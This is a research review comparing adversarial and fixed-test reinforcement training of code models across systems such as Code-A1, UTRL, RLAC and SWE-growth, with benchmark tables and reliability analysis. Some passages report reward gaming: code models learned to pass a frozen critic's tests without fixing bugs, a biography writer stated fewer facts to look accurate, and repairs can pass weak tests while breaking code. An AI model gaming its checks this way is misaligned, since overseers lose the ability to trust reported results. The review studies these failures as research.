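Code models trained adversarially have been about as good as those trained on fixed tests, and in several experiments slightly better. Most of the evidence comes from Code-A1, UTRL and TCS. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, in which a second model, the critic, reads a program and proposes a test case meant to break it. An outside validator checks the result. If the program fails a valid test, the critic's reward is 1 and the program's is 0. If the program passes, the rewards are reversed.

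For each of these four systems, the researchers also trained the same model on fixed tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single program.

| System | Code model | Measured on | Before training | Fixed tests | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Average of three benchmarks | 51.21 | 56.23 | 56.95 |
| Code-A1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Average of three benchmarks | 60.84 | 65.14 | 66.15 |
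| Code-A1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Average of three benchmarks | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.72 |
| UTRL | Qwen3-4B | TACO | about 7 to 8 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| TCS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TACO | 5.63 | 11.16 | 12.31 |
| TCS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 14.38 | 18.53 | 20.63 |
| RLAC | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Average of nine scores | 50.8 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| RLAC | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Average of nine scores | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

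The adversarial method is ahead in seven of the eight rows, but by at most 2.1 points. In every row, ordinary training on fixed tests accounts for more than half of the total improvement.

### What each comparison holds constant

Code-A1 has the cleanest comparison, since its adversarial and fixed-test runs started from the same model, used the same problems and lasted equally long. The adversarially trained models scored higher on all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, by margins ranging from 0.03 points on MBPP+ to 1.56 points (two or three problems) on HumanEval+. But the nine results come from only three pairs of training runs, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be.

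Code-A1 used more computation than the fixed-test run. Both generated eight programs per problem, but Code-A1 also generated 64 test suites and trained a second model. The fixed-test run might have matched Code-A1 if it had used a similar amount of computation to sample more programs.

Wang and colleagues call the fixed tests human-annotated, which may also overstate their quality. The tests come from KodCode-V1, which its creators describe as a synthetic dataset. If a language model wrote many of them, Code-A1 has shown only that its tests are slightly better than another model's.

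UTRL compares its generated tests with the tests supplied with TACO's contest problems. The code model trained on UTRL's tests solved 15.3% of the 945 evaluation problems, about six fewer problems than the model trained on TACO's tests. When trained on tests from GPT-4o, the same model solved less than 12%. After supervised training on the reference solutions, it solved only 3.6%, which was worse than before training. UTRL's 4-billion-parameter test generator therefore provided a more useful reward than GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, and nearly matched TACO's tests.

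The evaluation may favour the model trained on TACO's tests, because the scoring tests also come from TACO. In the HardTests experiments, TACO's tests accepted many wrong programs on hard problems. If training with UTRL's test generator helped the code model avoid some of the errors that TACO's tests miss, that improvement would not raise its score.

RLAC used 2,000 problems, while its fixed-test baseline, AceCoder-Rule, used about 22,000. RLAC still had the higher average with both starting models, although AceCoder-Rule scored higher on the full set of BigCodeBench tasks with natural-language instructions. Wu and colleagues describe AceCoder's tests as noisy and incomplete, so the fixed tests in this comparison were fairly weak. They also point out that RLAC ran about 192,000 test cases during training, compared with 7.86 million for AceCoder-Rule, but a language model had to write each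 of RLAC's tests, which takes much more computation than running a stored one.

The gains from TCS look large, but they don't show whether adversarial rewards for programs help. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.36% to 24.09% on TACO, from 0.72% to 6.66% on TACO's hardest problems, and from 28.56% to 37.03% on LiveCodeBench. TCS graded programs only on the dataset's tests, so the generated tests could help only if skills learned from writing tests carried over to writing programs. Xu and colleagues compared TCS with training on programs alone at 1.5 billion parameters, and the difference was 1.15 points on TACO and 2.10 on LiveCodeBench. The adversarial stage did not raise the 7-billion-parameter model's single-program score.

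CURE also graded programs on the dataset's tests. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 34.5% for its 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8% to 42.1% for its 14-billion-parameter model. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model improved only from 63.4% to 64.9%, but it trained for 50 steps, while the others trained for 350.

### Better tests or continual adaptation

Adversarial training could help because its tests are better than the dataset's, or because they keep changing as the code model improves. To measure the tests' quality separately, Wang and colleagues had different test generators write tests for the training problems, then kept those tests fixed while training the 1.5-billion-parameter code model. The last row gives Code-A1's result for comparison.

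| Tests used for training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |
| From the untrained test generator | 69.68 | 63.66 | 32.85 | 55.40 |
| From the generator after supervised training | 71.49 | 64.24 | 32.93 | 56.22 |
| From the generator after adversarial training | 71.67 | 64.42 | 34.17 | 56.75 |
| Changing throughout training (Code-A1) | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |

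Training on fixed tests from the finished generator accounts for 0.52 points of Code-A1's 0.72-point average lead over training on the dataset's tests. Continual adaptation adds the other 0.20 points, though on MBPP+ the fixed tests do better by more than a point. Without its store of failed tests, Code-A1 averaged 55.78, which is also lower than the average with fixed tests. Most of the gain at this model size therefore seems to come from having better tests.

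Tests from the untrained generator raised the average by 4.19 points, compared with 5.02 for the dataset's own tests. That generator predicts the right output for only about 18% of its tests, so the reference solution presumably corrected or removed most of the others. Most of the improvement apparently required only reasonable inputs with correct outputs.

The experiment shows that a new code model can get most of the benefit of adversarial training from a finished generator's tests, without adapting them again. A team that trains several code models could therefore run adversarial training once and reuse the tests. It would still need that first run to produce the generator, so the experiment does not show that adaptation is unnecessary.

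Continual adaptation also contributed little to UTRL's 15.3%, because the test generator stayed fixed throughout the code model's 330 training steps. The generator improved more in its second round, but Lee and colleagues ran that round for 170 steps instead of 50 and at five times the learning rate, so the improvement may not have come from harder programs. They did not train a code model on tests from the untrained generator, so their results don't show how much the generator's first 50 training steps contributed to the 15.3%.

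Wang and colleagues also kept the test generator fixed in the CURE experiment where training on generated tests matched training on the dataset's tests. The generator had only 4 billion parameters, but it was much better at programming than the 14-billion-parameter model it helped train. It solved 74.6% of LiveBench's coding problems with one program per problem, while the larger model had solved 36.4% before training. The experiment is therefore closer to learning from a stronger teacher than to competition between evenly matched models.

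RLAC provides the best evidence that adapting the tests helps. Wu and colleagues compared the trained critic with a frozen copy that kept writing tests without learning. HumanEval scores rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one. HumanEval has 164 problems, so these gains amount to one more problem solved with the frozen critic and three more with the trained one.

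The critics' tests differ more clearly. The share of the frozen critic's tests that correctly exposed an error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Some decline is natural as programs improve, because correct programs have no errors to expose, but the trained critic's share stayed higher even though it faced better programs. Wu and colleagues report that the frozen critic's tests became small variations on earlier ones, and that the code model learned to pass them without really fixing its bugs.

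They found a similar pattern when a model wrote short biographies and the critic picked out claims that might be false. Against a frozen critic, the model became more accurate mainly by stating fewer facts, and the average number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8. Against a trained critic, it was about as accurate, but the number of correct facts rose to 21.6.

Adaptation may matter more in RLAC than in Code-A1 because RLAC runs only one or two generated tests on each program per round. A code model can learn to evade a critic that keeps checking for the same few mistakes. Code-A1 runs every program on 40 new test cases, so its tests are less likely to have predictable gaps. Neither team tested this explanation.

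### Training on tests with wrong answers

Li and colleagues, who developed ATGen, used its finished test generator to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs. For comparison, they also used tests from UTGen, a generator trained on fixed examples, and from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without further training. ATGen's tests produced the best code model on both APPS and Codeforces problems. The experiment did not include training with human-written tests, so it does not show whether ATGen's tests can fully replace them.

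The training curves suggest that the untrained model's tests were too hard. The reward was the average of three parts, two for formatting and one for the pass rate. It levelled off at about 0.7 although both formatting parts had reached their maximum of 1, so the pass rate must have been only about 0.1. Li and colleagues attribute the plateau to tests too ineffective to provide a useful signal.

ATGen's advantage in this experiment probably comes mainly from writing more tests with correct expected outputs. When Li and colleagues evaluated the generators separately, 27% of the untrained model's tests had the correct output, compared with 32% for UTGen and 74% for ATGen. Unless a reference solution removed the errors, most tests from the two weaker generators would have failed correct programs as well as wrong ones.

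The adversarial loop may have contributed little to that advantage. ATGen's test generator was 72% accurate without the loop, but Li and colleagues did not use that version to train a code model.

A separate experiment compares ATGen's tests with human-written ones, but only for choosing between finished programs. With ten tests per problem, the chosen program was correct on 38.3% of APPS problems using the human-written tests, 35.0% using ATGen's and 30.7% using UTGen's.

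### How reliable the differences are

Most of the score differences between models trained on adversarial tests and models trained on fixed tests are too small to trust from one training run. Code-A1, UTRL and TCS report single scores without error bars. RLAC repeated its biography experiments with several random seeds, but its code results are also single scores. Code-A1 sampled 32 programs per problem, which measures a finished model more precisely but doesn't show how much the score would change if the model were trained again.

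The choice of evaluation problems adds further uncertainty. A score of about 15% on 945 problems has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. UTRL's deficit of 0.6 points is well within that range, although comparing both models on the same problems reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Its lead of more than three points over training on GPT-4o's tests is harder to attribute to chance.

Comparisons between adversarial systems are even less reliable, because the systems start from different models. Wang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter Code-A1 model beats CURE's 14-billion-parameter model by 70.72 to 68.05, but Code-A1's starting model already scored 68.35 before adversarial training. They acknowledge that the different starting models affect the comparison, yet present the result as evidence that adversarial training is more efficient.

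These experiments cover models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, working mostly on short Python functions or contest problems. Code-A1's lead over fixed tests was smallest for its largest model, at 0.35 points. The lead might disappear in larger models, or these benchmarks might be too easy to show it, since the 7-billion-parameter model already solved about 85% of HumanEval+. Each Code-A1 test is one function call and its expected result, so the tests exclude programs that keep information between calls or communicate through input and output.

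Adversarial training still needs a reliable outside check. In RLAC's biography task, factual accuracy was 0.619 before training, 0.817 after training with the validator's judgements, and 0.607 after training with random ones. For code, the outside check is usually a reference solution or a trusted test suite.

### Direct measurements of the two failures

Two measurements would show directly whether test difficulty is harming the code model: the share of groups in which every program gets the same reward, and the share of rewarded programs that are wrong. The main results for Code-A1, UTRL, CURE, ATGen, TCS and RLAC include neither. Researchers have mostly inferred both problems from average rewards, test scores and final benchmark results.

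CURE comes close to directly measuring how often tests are too easy by estimating how often wrong programs pass a correct generated test. But a program usually has to pass many tests, and it may pass or fail several of them for the same reason, so the chance of passing one test is not enough to calculate how many wrong programs would pass a whole suite.

UTRL's catch rates are more useful because they apply to whole test suites. However, the estimate that nearly half of the wrong programs went undetected combines two separate averages and leaves out the partial credit UTRL gives to programs that fail some tests. RLAC's detection rates show whether the critic keeps finding errors, but not how many it misses.

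There is less evidence on tests that are too hard for the code model. The low rewards in TCS's early experiments show that the test generator's task was too hard, but they don't show whether the code model's task was. ATGen's training curves imply a pass rate of about 10% on the untrained generator's tests. Even at that rate, some groups may have contained programs with different pass rates, which would have provided a training signal.

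Researchers have made both measurements with tests that did not adapt to the code model. Zhang used a second test suite to count wrong programs that earned reward, and *SWE-growth* counts groups that contain both successes and failures. An adversarial experiment could make both measurements by recording uniform groups at each step and running a sample of rewarded programs on a hidden, stricter suite. With partial credit, it would also need to record groups in which a single test case decides the ranking.

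Breaking both measurements down by solve rate would also help. Harder tests might improve training on problems the code model often solves but remove the training signal on problems it almost never solves, without changing the benchmark average.

### Larger models and whole repositories

For larger software projects, researchers have applied adversarial training to bugs instead of tests. One model introduces a bug into working code, and another tries to repair it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes SSR, in which a single model learns both roles through reinforcement learning. Training starts from an early checkpoint of CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta that is more than twice the size of the largest model in the experiments with generated tests. The evaluation uses SWE-bench Verified and the more complex SWE-Bench Pro.

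SSR's bug writer, like a test generator, can make its tasks too easy. When it was given a simple prompt, its bugs became superficial one-line changes, which gave the repairer little to learn from. Other methods of introducing bugs worked better, although self-play improved the model with every method.

SSR also provides evidence that continual adaptation helps. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play performed worse than one that kept creating new bugs. This may be because a saved bug stops providing a training signal once the model can repair it every time, whereas new bugs give it new tasks. Writing bugs may also directly improve the model's ability to repair them, since both roles share the same weights. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. In Code-A1, by contrast, fixed tests from the finished generator preserved most of the benefit.

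Starting from working code also guarantees that a repair exists, since undoing the change restores the original program. This avoids some of the impossible tasks that a wrong expected output can create. However, it does not make the repository's tests any stricter, so a repair that passes them but breaks something they do not cover can still earn full reward, however difficult the original bug was.

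*SWE-growth* adds a third model to control difficulty. One model introduces bugs into a repository and a second, the student, learns to repair them. Both start from the same base model but train on separate rewards. The third model, a frozen teacher, attempts the same repairs with the same limit on its interactions with the code. Before self-play begins, the bug writer trains on examples based on real, resolved software issues in several programming languages. Its bugs enter the training set only if they pass a series of checks that run the code.

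The teacher plays a similar role to the stronger second agent in PAIRED, because the teacher's success shows that a task can be solved within the allowed number of interactions. But the student repeatedly failed tasks that the teacher could solve, which showed that a solvable task can still be too hard for the student to learn from.
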